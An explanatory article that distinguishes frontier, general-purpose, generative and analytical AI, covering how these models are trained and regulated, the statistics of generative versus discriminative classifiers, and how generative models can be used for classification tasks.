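# Frontier AI models, and the difference between generative and analytical AI

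## What do "frontier", "general-purpose", "generative" and "analytical" mean?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and use them to run chatbots, coding tools and software agents. Generative AI is a wider class that includes any AI that produces new content, such as text, images, audio, video or code. Analytical AI, also known as predictive AI, returns a label, score, ranking or forecast about the data it receives. Examples include spam filters and the models banks use to estimate whether a borrower will repay.

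"Generative", "general-purpose" and "frontier" mean different things, though public debate often uses them almost interchangeably for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. A developer's legal position can depend on which term applies. The European Union, California and New York now place special duties on the developers of the most capable models, and the EU has separate rules for AI in sensitive uses such as lending and hiring.

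### Models, parameters and training

An AI model is a mathematical function that calculates output numbers from input numbers. Surrounding software turns text, pictures or bank records into numbers and turns the result back into something a person can read. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the calculation. A very simple credit model, for example, might have three inputs: an applicant's income, debts and missed payments. It multiplies each input by a parameter, adds the results and a fourth parameter together, and converts the total into a probability of default. Those four parameters determine the probability the model gives for any applicant. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2.

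Developers set these values by training the model. They run it on examples, called training data, measure its errors, and use an algorithm to adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces those errors. For the credit model, the training data would be past loans, each labeled with whether the borrower repaid.

Larger models use deep learning, which passes the data through many layers of simple connected units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model whose early layers learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These features emerge from training, without a programmer specifying them. The strength of a connection between two units is called a "weight". Weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, which is why people call a model "open-weight" when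 its developer lets anyone download its parameters.

The credit model needs only one round of training on a lender's own records, but a large language model needs more than one, beginning with pre-training. Developers gather and filter a huge amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet, and train the model on a simple task such as predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label it. Researchers call this self-supervision. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions.

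Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on selected examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on which of two answers a human reviewer preferred, or on whether code or a mathematical answer passed an automatic check. This stage usually needs less computing power but more human labour than pre-training.

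Use, or inference, happens each time someone puts a question to the finished model. The model applies its parameters to the new input, normally without changing them. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, which takes more computing power and tends to give better results on hard problems. Bengio and colleagues found that, from January 2025, improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. This makes it harder to judge a model by its size or initial training.

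A model is only one part of the product that people see. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content.

### Where the terms come from

More than a hundred researchers at Stanford University (Bommasani and colleagues) introduced "foundation model", the oldest of the newer labels, in August 2021. They used it for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Developers had tended to build a new model for each task but were now adapting a few large ones, and the group wanted a name for this change that people outside machine learning could understand. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the approach was already spreading to images and protein sequences. They also considered "general-purpose model", but thought it didn't convey that these models are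 unfinished and need adapting. "Foundation" also served as a warning that every application built on a flawed model inherits its flaws.

European legislators still chose the term "general-purpose". The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI by its use, from prohibited and high-risk uses to those with minimal risk. As Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a model without a specific purpose does not fit naturally into such a scheme. The gap became hard to ignore when ChatGPT suddenly became popular after November 2022. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 defined foundation models and general-purpose AI systems separately. The final Act dropped "foundation model" and has no separate category for generative AI. Its definition of general-purpose models requires "significant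 generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, as reproduced in *General-purpose AI models* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. This let legislators attach duties to a model's developer before anyone had decided what to use the model for.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They avoided "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the EU's usage, and described frontier systems as a smaller, more advanced class. Their definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. They argued that a model built to find toxic compounds, for example, calls for more targeted rules.

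Some of the co-authors preferred to define the frontier by novelty, as development that pushes at the edge of what AI can do. Toner and Fist, reporting in October 2023 on workshops about frontier regulation, also favoured that definition, noting that a fixed risk threshold would eventually include models far behind the state of the art, which is not what "frontier" ordinarily means. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, likewise uses the word for the current state of the art. It named seven models from seven companies as frontier in May 2026 and stressed that the list constantly changes. There is still no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) lists several competing ones, and also reports the view of critics that the term is hype that draws attention away from present harms.

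"Analytical AI" comes from business writing. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital used the term in its essay *Generative AI*, which Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022) dates to the last week of September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. The essay contrasted machines that find patterns in existing data, to detect fraud or estimate a delivery time, with machines that create something new. In December 2024, Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and the strategist Peter High used the term in Harvard Business Review's *How Gen AI and Analytical AI Differ* (2024). They were concerned that executives who had discovered AI through ChatGPT might overlook an older and better-established kind that most large companies still relied on.

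Davenport and High also tied the term to a type of data. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary in *The Key Differences Between Analytical and Generative AI*, analytical AI works on structured data, typically rows and columns of numbers, while generative AI works on text, images and sound. This definition is too restrictive, and a model's output is a better guide to its type than its input. For example, a model that checks a brain scan for a tumour takes an image as input but returns a label, so it is analytical.

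### Rank, breadth and output

These terms describe different things about a model. "Frontier" describes how a model compares with others at a given date, so a model can lose the label without changing. "General-purpose" describes how many kinds of task a model can perform, while "generative" and "analytical" describe what it produces. A model that only composes music is generative but narrow, and improving its music would not make it general-purpose.

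The labels overlap. By the usual definitions, every frontier model is also general-purpose, and many models are both general-purpose and generative. *Recital 99* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, gives large generative models as a "typical example" of general-purpose models, because generating content flexibly suits so many tasks. The table places five common kinds of AI on all three scales.

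| Example | Frontier? | General-purpose? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot | Yes, until newer models overtake it | Yes | Generative |
| Small open language model | No | Usually | Generative |
| Text-to-image model | Not usually, even if it leads its own field | Normally yes under the EU's test, if large enough | Generative |
| Credit-scoring model | No | No | Analytical |
| Weather forecaster | No, even if it leads its own field | No | Analytical |

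The chatbot is easy to classify, although it can also sort emails or grade essays on request, which makes its entry in the last column less clear-cut. The small language model is harder to classify. A recital quoted by the European Commission treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and developers trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. The Commission's later guidelines instead rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the indicative test as more than 10²³ floating-point operations and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text.

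A smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one if its developer trains it on far more data. In the Commission's worked examples, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10²² operations and falls below the threshold, while a model with only 1 billion parameters exceeds it, having used 6.5 × 10²³. The Commission does not treat the threshold as absolute, so a model below it may still qualify if it is general enough.

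There is no agreed unit for measuring a model's breadth, so classifying a model as general-purpose is a matter of judgement. Text-to-image models produce only pictures, but people use the pictures for advertising, product design, games and much else, so their breadth depends on what counts as a distinct task. The Commission includes them in its test, and Bengio and colleagues also list image generators as general-purpose. Anderljung and colleagues, however, gave a model that only generates music as an example of limited range, and it is not obvious why pictures should be treated differently. Specialists disagree about science models too. Toner and Fist cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a narrow model. Bengio and colleagues class its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related problems, such as predicting how proteins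 interact.

The two analytical examples are clearer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When to Use GenAI Versus Predictive AI* treats predicting loan defaults as a standard use of machine learning, and a model built for it does nothing else. A weather-forecasting model may take as much computing power to train as a language model, but the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists weather forecasting, transcription and image upscaling among the specialised functions that keep a model outside the general-purpose category.

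### What depends on the labels

In the EU, a developer that places a general-purpose model on the market must normally keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. California and New York instead impose duties on developers of "frontier" models. According to Sexton, these duties include reporting incidents and publishing risk assessments.

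A lender's credit model triggers none of this, but it is still regulated. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, covers "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", so it includes both analytical and generative systems. The Act classes credit assessment as a high-risk use, which brings duties however modest the model is. According to the legal news service Mondaq, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

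The labels also determine what testers look for. Evaluators check frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A credit model has no such abilities, but it can still turn down applicants unfairly. Toner and Fist warned in 2023 that algorithmic discrimination, like disinformation and job displacement, does not come mainly from the most advanced systems, and that policymakers who regulated only frontier models would neglect it.

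## How does a generative model work differently from one that only analyses?

Long before anyone spoke of generative AI, statisticians distinguished generative from discriminative models by what each learns from its training data. Let x stand for an input, such as an email, and y for a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". A discriminative model learns only p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative model learns the distribution of the data themselves, which may be p(x), the probability of each possible input, or p(x,y), the probability of each combination of input and label.

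A program that has p(x) can draw new examples from it, just as it could simulate rolls of a loaded die from the odds of each face. It cannot draw new examples from p(y|x), which only gives the probability of each label for a given input.

Wellesley College's *Classifying with Regression*, a set of teaching slides, illustrates the difference with pictures of cats and dogs. A generative classifier builds one model of cat pictures, covering whiskers, ears and eyes, and another of dog pictures, then checks which fits a new picture better. A discriminative classifier only has to tell cats from dogs. If the dogs in the training pictures wear collars and the cats do not, it can rely on collars alone.

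### A spam filter built both ways

Suppose that 20% of a company's email is spam, and that the word "prize" appears in 30% of spam and 1% of other email. A spam filter has to estimate the chance that an email containing "prize" is spam.

A generative filter learns those three percentages from past mail and uses them to calculate how likely an email containing "prize" is to be spam. Out of 1,000 emails, 60 would be spam containing the word (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3) and 8 would be legitimate emails containing it (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.01). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, then gives a spam probability of 60/(60 + 8), or about 88%.

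A discriminative filter calculates that figure directly. The usual method is logistic regression, which has the same form as the simple credit model described earlier. It computes a score z = wx + b, where x is 1 if the email contains "prize" and 0 otherwise, and converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training on the same thousand emails gives b ≈ −1.73 and w ≈ 3.75. An email with the word scores about 2.0, which converts to 88%, and an email without it scores −1.73, or 15%.

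The two filters agree on every email but contain different information. The generative filter can also make up an email. It picks "spam" with a probability of 20%, then includes "prize" with a probability of 30%. With percentages for thousands of words, it would produce a plausible list of spam vocabulary, but not a sentence, because it has no information about word order. The discriminative filter cannot produce even a list, because it does not record how often words appear in email. Its two parameters would be the same if "prize" were ten times as common, as long as the share of spam stayed the same among emails with the word and among those without it.

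Real spam filters use many words, and a generative filter can't estimate a probability for every combination of them, because a thousand words can be present or absent in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The simplest solution is naive Bayes, which assumes that words occur independently of one another within spam and within other mail, so the filter can multiply their percentages.

This assumption is often wrong. If "winner" appears in exactly the same emails as "prize", it adds no information and the right answer is still 88%. But naive Bayes counts the evidence twice, comparing 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 with 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01, and gets 99.6%. Logistic regression can split the weight of 3.75 between the two words and still return 88%. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison use redundant inputs like these to explain why logistic regression tends to do better when there is plenty of training data.

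### Which kind classifies better?

By 2001 most researchers preferred discriminative classifiers. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik had argued that researchers should solve classification problems directly, without first solving the more general problem of modelling the data. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) showed that this advice could be wrong when training data are scarce.

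The comparison uses naive Bayes and logistic regression because the two are closely matched. Each gives every input a weight, adds up the weights that apply, and picks a label according to whether the total is above or below zero. They differ in how they choose the weights. Naive Bayes calculates each one separately from frequencies, while logistic regression adjusts them all together to fit the labels.

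Their first result is that, with unlimited training data, logistic regression reaches the lowest error rate possible for any classifier of this form. Naive Bayes produces a classifier of the same form, so at best it can match that rate.

They also compared how much data each method needs to get close to its own final error rate. With n inputs, logistic regression needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to n, while for naive Bayes the number may grow only in proportion to the logarithm of n. Going from a thousand inputs to a million makes n a thousand times larger but only doubles its logarithm.

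Naive Bayes has this advantage because each of its parameters is a frequency, such as the share of spam that contains "prize". The chance of a seriously wrong estimate falls exponentially as examples accumulate, so a modest number of examples is enough to get thousands of frequencies about right at once. Small errors in thousands of frequencies could still add up to wrong predictions. To rule this out, Ng and Jordan also assumed, roughly, that a fixed share of the inputs is informative about the label and that few cases fall close to the boundary between the labels.

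If both results hold, naive Bayes should be more accurate when training examples are few, and logistic regression should overtake it as they accumulate. Ng and Jordan called these "two distinct regimes" and looked for them in 15 public datasets, averaging results across 1,000 random splits of each into training and test data. Most showed the pattern, but in a few, mainly very small ones, logistic regression never caught up.

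Later work found the pattern less dependable. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and saw the two regimes in all eight datasets with continuous inputs but in only three of the seven with discrete inputs. In their 16 simulated datasets, a generative model was best at every sample size when the data satisfied its assumptions. When the data badly violated them, logistic regression generally won, and the generative model showed no convincing early lead. The simulations are a weak test of the claim about speed, since they used only two inputs and the gap between n and its logarithm matters most when n is large. Xue and Titterington make a stronger objection to pairing naive Bayes with logistic regression, which is that the independence assumption handicaps naive Bayes in particular. Many generative models do without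 that assumption, so a result about naive Bayes may not apply to generative models as a class.

Theorists have both extended the result and found limits to it. *Discriminative Learning can Succeed where Generative Learning Fails* (Long, Servedio and Simon, 2007) constructs a problem that a discriminative algorithm can solve but that no algorithm can solve by modelling each class separately. The original proof also had a weakness: it assumed that logistic regression could directly minimise its number of mistakes, when in practice it minimises a smoother measure of error. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves the same growth rates using the smoother measure, and for more than two labels. It also finds that naive Bayes still learns faster than logistic regression when the inputs are features extracted by modern image networks.

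Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, tested the pattern on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They trained five kinds of classifier on nine text datasets, in 2,835 runs. The results depended on the size of the network. With one layer, no generative model did best with few examples. With six layers, a generative model did best with few examples and the discriminative one overtook it with more, which is the classic pattern. With twelve layers, generative models again did best with few examples, but the discriminative model no longer came first with many. Kasa and colleagues trained every network from scratch, so their findings do not cover models already trained on a large part of the internet.

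The 2001 paper is therefore best read as a result about two simple classifiers. It does not show whether generative models are better or worse at analysis in general, or how well a model can write or draw.

### How a language model writes

To write an email, a model needs probabilities for which words follow which, and therefore for whole texts. There are far too many texts to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens.

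The chain rule of probability reduces this problem to a series of smaller ones. It states that the probability of a sequence equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂|t₁) × p(t₃|t₁, t₂) × … × p(tₙ|t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "You" a 1% chance of opening a text, "won" a 2% chance after "You", "a" a 30% chance after "You won", and "prize" a 10% chance after "You won a". By the chain rule, the probability of "You won a prize" is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1, or six in a million. The chain rule is always true and, unlike naive Bayes, does not assume that words are independent. The only approximation is in the model's estimates of the individual factors.

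A single neural network learns to estimate all of these factors. It takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During pre-training, software runs the network on real text and compares its probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The loss, or penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. If it gave "prize" 10%, the loss is 2.3. At 50% the loss would be 0.7, and at 100% zero. Training reduces the average loss. *Large Language Models* (2025), a physics paper, puts the usual amount of pre-training data at between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ tokens.

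This procedure trains a generative model in the statistical sense because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The losses for the four words of "You won a prize" add up to 12.0, which is the negative logarithm of six in a million. Reducing the loss on each token therefore raises p(x), the probability that the model assigns to real text as a whole. Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity.

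A trained network can write by repeating one short procedure. It computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, and the network runs again with that token added to the text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the example of a question about how machine learning relates to epistemology, the study of knowledge. The answer had reached "the process of knowledge", and the model continued with "acquisition", then a comma, then "justification", each in a separate step. Because the choice is random, a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The software can instead pick the most probable token every time.

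Each of these steps closely resembles what a discriminative model does. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that predicting the next word is a classification task in which every word in the vocabulary is a possible label. A language model is generative because it chains these classifications together until they cover a whole text.

The notation can also mislead when a model responds to a prompt. A chatbot estimates the probability of an answer given a question, and an image generator estimates the probability of a picture given a caption. Both have the form p(y|x), like the spam filter. The practical difference is that the spam filter's y is one of two labels its developer fixed in advance, while a chatbot's y can be any text, including text that nobody has written before.

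Post-training changes the model's probabilities but not how it generates text. It makes rewarded answers more likely, which moves the model away from the distribution of its original training text. As a result, a finished chatbot predicts internet text less accurately than the base model it came from.

### How a diffusion model draws

Unlike text, a picture has no natural starting point, so many image generators use diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), leading generators of images, audio and video use the same method.

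Training begins by spoiling real pictures. A program takes a picture and adds a little random noise to every pixel, over and over, until nothing of the original remains. There is a shortcut that reaches any noise level in one step:

noisy picture = √α × original + √(1 − α) × noise

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original remains, and the noise is a random number drawn from a bell curve for each pixel. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, α is 0.25, and the random number is −0.6, the noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × (−0.6), or about −0.12.

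The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the noise the program added. If the network correctly estimates the noise in the pixel above as −0.6, simple arithmetic recovers the original value of 0.8. In practice the estimate cannot be exact, because many pictures could have produced the same noisy one. The best estimate corresponds to an average of those pictures, which is blurry when the noise is heavy.

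This is why the model generates a picture in many small steps. It starts with pure noise, estimates the noise, removes a small part of it, and repeats this on the slightly cleaner result. The basic method typically takes 1,000 steps, according to *DiffuSE* (2025), a paper on chip design. The broad layout appears before the details. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that this gradual refinement is slower than producing a picture in one go, but lets developers steer the result at every step, for example towards a caption. Faster versions need only a few steps, or even one.

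Lai and colleagues explain the connection between removing noise and p(x) in terms of slopes. If p(x) were a landscape with realistic pictures on high ground, a denoising network would learn which way is uphill from any point. The model can follow these directions to a realistic picture without calculating that picture's probability. A language model, by contrast, gives the probability of any text directly.

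Diffusion also works for text. In the version that Kasa and colleagues tested, the program replaces tokens with a blank symbol instead of adding noise, until the whole text is blank, and the model learns to fill in the blanks. So although most current language models write word by word, text generation does not require it.

### Learning with and without labels

Spam filters need supervised training. People collect emails and mark each one as spam or legitimate, and the model learns to reproduce those marks. Labelling takes work, which limits the amount of data, and the labels fix the task in advance. A model trained only on spam labels cannot sort emails by language or summarise them.

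Language models and diffusion models learn by self-supervision, where the correct answer is the next token for a language model and the added noise for a diffusion model. Wang and Barocas (2025) observe in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that this is technically still supervised learning, with a definite task and correct answers.

Training without human labels lets developers use far more text than anyone could label, and that text covers almost every subject. Predicting the next token takes different knowledge in a recipe, a court judgment and a computer program, so a model trained on this one task learns a great deal that is useful for other tasks. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that many language tasks no longer need large-scale supervised training of their own.

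However, the training method does not determine what a model produces. A developer can take a network that learned from unlabeled text, train it further on a few thousand labeled emails, and end up with a spam filter. A weather model returns forecasts, yet it can learn from decades of records without human labeling, because each day's weather is the correct answer to a forecast made the day before. Image generators, by contrast, produce new content, but they usually learn to follow prompts from captions that people wrote.

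### Three meanings of "generative"

Writers on AI policy use "generative" in three senses, often without specifying which they mean. A generative model can be one that learns the distribution of its data, one that learned through self-supervision on broad data, or one that produces new content. Wang and Barocas found the second and third senses in definitions of generative AI. Some legislative proposals just add "content" to the list of outputs that an AI system might produce, while other descriptions focus on the model's training and size. Wang and Barocas themselves define generative AI mainly by self-supervision and the absence of a more specific training task.

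The choice of sense hardly matters for a large language model, which is generative in all three. It matters a great deal for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting hidden tokens, 15% of those in a text, from the words on both sides. Much like GPT models, it trains by self-supervision on raw text. But BERT does not write fluently, and people mostly use it as a basis for classification and search. Wang and Barocas acknowledge in a footnote that BERT does not fit their definition well.

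It is also unclear whether BERT is generative in the statistical sense. It learns the probability of a hidden word given the words around it. These probabilities cannot be multiplied by the chain rule to give the probability of a whole text, because the estimate for each word would depend on its neighbours, whose estimates would in turn depend on that word. Kasa and colleagues call this kind of model "pseudo-generative". They also report other researchers' finding that the loss for text diffusion is a weighted sum of BERT-style losses. The main difference is that a text diffusion model is trained with every proportion of the text hidden, from almost none to all of it, and so learns to generate text from nothing. A fairly small change to BERT's training is therefore enough to produce a model that can write.

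The table applies the three senses to the models described above.

| Model | Learns the distribution of its data? | Self-supervised? | Produces new content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression spam filter | No | No | No |
| Naive Bayes spam filter | Yes, crudely | No | No, beyond lists of words |
| BERT | Approximately | Yes | Not fluently |
| BERT with further training on labeled spam | No | Only in pre-training | No |
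| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diffusion image generator | Yes | Yes, though captions usually come from people | Yes |

"Discriminative" and "analytical" are different categories. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, is analytical AI because it only gives its user a label, but statisticians class it as generative rather than discriminative. Policymakers who write about generative AI do not mean such filters, so the statistical sense of "generative" is the least useful of the three for law.

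The EU's rules draw on both of the other senses. The recital with the billion-parameter test refers to self-supervised training, while the Commission's later test depends on what a model can generate. A model like BERT could meet the training condition and fail the output condition. The two senses also conflict when a bank further trains a large language model to score loan applicants. The model outputs a score, so it is analytical by the output standard. Wang and Barocas would still call it generative, on the grounds that further training modifies an existing general model rather than building a new one for the task.

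## Can one model both generate and analyse?

A bank can get loan scores from a language model without training it further. It can describe an applicant in a prompt and ask for the answer "repay" or "default". It can also read the probabilities the model gives to those two answers, or train a small classifier on the numbers the model computes internally. Each method uses a generative model for an analytical task. Image and video generators can do analytical work too, and some forecasting systems make predictions by generating new data.

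### Getting a label from a language model

Prompting for a label is the simplest way to classify with a generative model. The model writes an answer token by token, and software matches the text to one of the permitted labels. This works with any chatbot and needs no training data, but the answer comes without a reliable probability and may not match any label. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) reports that rephrasing a classification task as a yes/no question made half of the answers from one open model, Llama-3.3-70B, unusable.

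In the second method, the model doesn't write an answer. The prompt lists the options under letters, such as A for spam and B for legitimate email. The model computes a score for every token that could come next, and software reads only the scores for A and B and converts them into probabilities. With two options, the conversion uses the same formula as the discriminative spam filter, where z is now A's score minus B's. If A scores 2.0 higher than B, the probability of spam is 88%. Answers of several tokens take more work. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that the probability of such an answer is a product of chain-rule factors, and that the probabilities of all the permitted answers can add up to less than one because the model also assigns some probability to other text.

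The third method feeds the model's internal representations to a simple classifier. Each layer of the network turns its input into a long list of numbers, and the classifier can use the list from the last layer. The developer trains the classifier on labeled examples and leaves the language model unchanged.

*Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) tests the second and third methods on the same model, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. The researchers wrote or collected 2,352 multiple-choice questions, such as which team should handle a customer's request. The score averages accuracy and calibration, which measures how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Gemma scored 79.6 out of 100 using the letter probabilities and 78.9 using a classifier trained on its internal representations. Jev, a commercial model that the company TypeSafe built for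 such decisions, scored 80.1.

Further training of the language model itself raised the score to 89.0. That gain may not carry over to other tasks, because Geuter and colleagues used the same questions to choose some of their training settings. On seven public datasets that they kept out of training, accuracy averaged 88.4% before the extra training and 88.2% after it, compared with 88.0% for Jev.

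Gemma's raw probabilities were far too confident and would have badly misled a bank that used them to set interest rates. The researchers corrected this by dividing the scores by a constant, which was 6 for multiple-choice questions. If answer A scores 12 higher than answer B, the raw probability of A is 99.9994%. Dividing by 6 reduces the gap to 2 and the probability to 88%. The preferred answer stays the same, but this correction alone raised the overall score from 72.9 to 79.6.

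Companies now sell language models that work only in this way. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines them as models that take some information, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option but no text. Unlike an ordinary classifier, such a model accepts new options with every request. OpenAI offers its small model GPT-6 Luna in both forms, as a text generator and as GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Zhang and colleagues gave both versions the same tasks:

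| Task | Measure (higher is better) | GPT-6 Luna, writing its answer | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying rows of a table | Macro-F1, which weights all classes equally | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| Checking claims against a table | Accuracy | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| Detecting anomalies | AUROC, where 50 is chance | 77.3 | 80.5 |

The decision version was usually much faster, taking about a tenth of a second per row or sample, compared with 0.7 seconds or more for the text version. However, it was still sensitive to the order of the options, a common weakness in language models. Reversing the order changed 23% of its row classifications, nearly always in favour of the option now listed first. Logistic regression cannot make this error because it receives no list of options.

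Generating text can also improve a model's analysis. When Geuter and colleagues let the model write up to 512 tokens of reasoning on the half of the questions where it was least sure, its score rose from 89.0 to 94.1, and the average time per decision rose from 58 milliseconds to about two seconds. The final output is still a set of probabilities, but for those questions the model generates text before producing them.

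### Using image and video generators to analyse pictures

The 2023 paper *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* showed that a diffusion model built to generate images can also classify them without extra training. To decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, a program adds noise to the photograph and has the model estimate that noise, once with a caption naming a cat and once with a caption naming a dog. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the caption with the smaller average error. The generative cat-and-dog classifier described earlier works on the same principle.

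The method performed almost as well as leading discriminative classifiers, and it held up better on unfamiliar kinds of images. Its main drawback was speed, because the network has to run separately for every possible class. Classifying one photograph among a thousand classes would require a thousand sets of noise estimates.

Newer generators can analyse a picture by drawing the answer. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with the video generator Veo 3 in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). They gave it a picture and an instruction, such as to cover each object in a different flat colour, and then evaluated the frames it produced. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they scored numerically.

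Veo 3 could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for, but specialist models were still better. On edge detection it scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialist. Veo 3's score overstates what a user would get, because it is the best of ten attempts and a user without the correct answer would not know which to pick. Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking for a green background instead of a white one raised the segmentation score from 0.66 to 0.74, possibly because green screens are common in video. Veo may not have solved all the tasks itself, since a language model rewrites users' prompts before they reach it. Wiedemer and colleagues checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve several key tasks, such as mazes, but they attribute the Sudoku solutions to the rewriter.

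By April 2026, a little extra training had closed much of the gap. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, extra training on its usual data mixed with a small amount of image-analysis data. The resulting model, Vision Banana, marks objects in colours that software can read back. If told to paint a skateboard pure yellow, it returns a picture in which the yellow pixels show the skateboard's outline.

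On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, Vision Banana scored 69.9 out of 100 for how well its regions overlapped the correct ones. SAM 3, a specialist segmentation model from Meta, scored 65.2. Neither had trained on Cityscapes, and a specialist model trained on it scored 84.2. Vision Banana also remained a good image generator. Human raters preferred its pictures to those of the original model 53.5% of the time, and its edits 47.8%.

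Without such training, results are more mixed. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, September 2026) compared image generators with specialist models on 11 benchmarks, using 500 images from each. For estimating distances in indoor photographs, Nano Banana Pro had an average error of 12.3%, against 4.5% for the specialist Depth Anything V2. For outlining objects in manga drawings, which look nothing like photographs, Nano Banana Pro scored 55.9, against 18.0 for the best specialist. Several other generators failed to produce usable answers. Specialists were also faster: Depth Anything V2 processed 828 images a minute, while an open image generator on the same type of chip processed 1.5.

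In *Iris-Z*, Cañada and Garabito (2026) further trained an existing image generator to produce pictures and their depth together. The resulting model can also estimate depth in photographs, using the same parameters. It beat the leading specialist models on established depth benchmarks while keeping its ability to generate images.

### Good generation does not guarantee good analysis

People who can write a good summary of an article can normally answer questions about it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that AI models, unlike people, can produce impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. Controlled experiments with text and images supported the idea, although the results varied between tasks.

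Later work found that models can also understand more than they can generate. *GIR-Bench* (2025) tested models that both interpret and produce images, and found that they often had the knowledge a picture required but did not use it when drawing. One cause was that many "unified" models consist of a language model joined to a separate image generator by a limited connection, and information gets lost between them. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested nine unified models on questions they could answer with either text or a picture, and found that the gap persisted across their different designs.

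Current leading models are much stronger, but their analytical ability is uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

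The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter measure was the chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%. Even a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all 16 correctly only 85% of the time.

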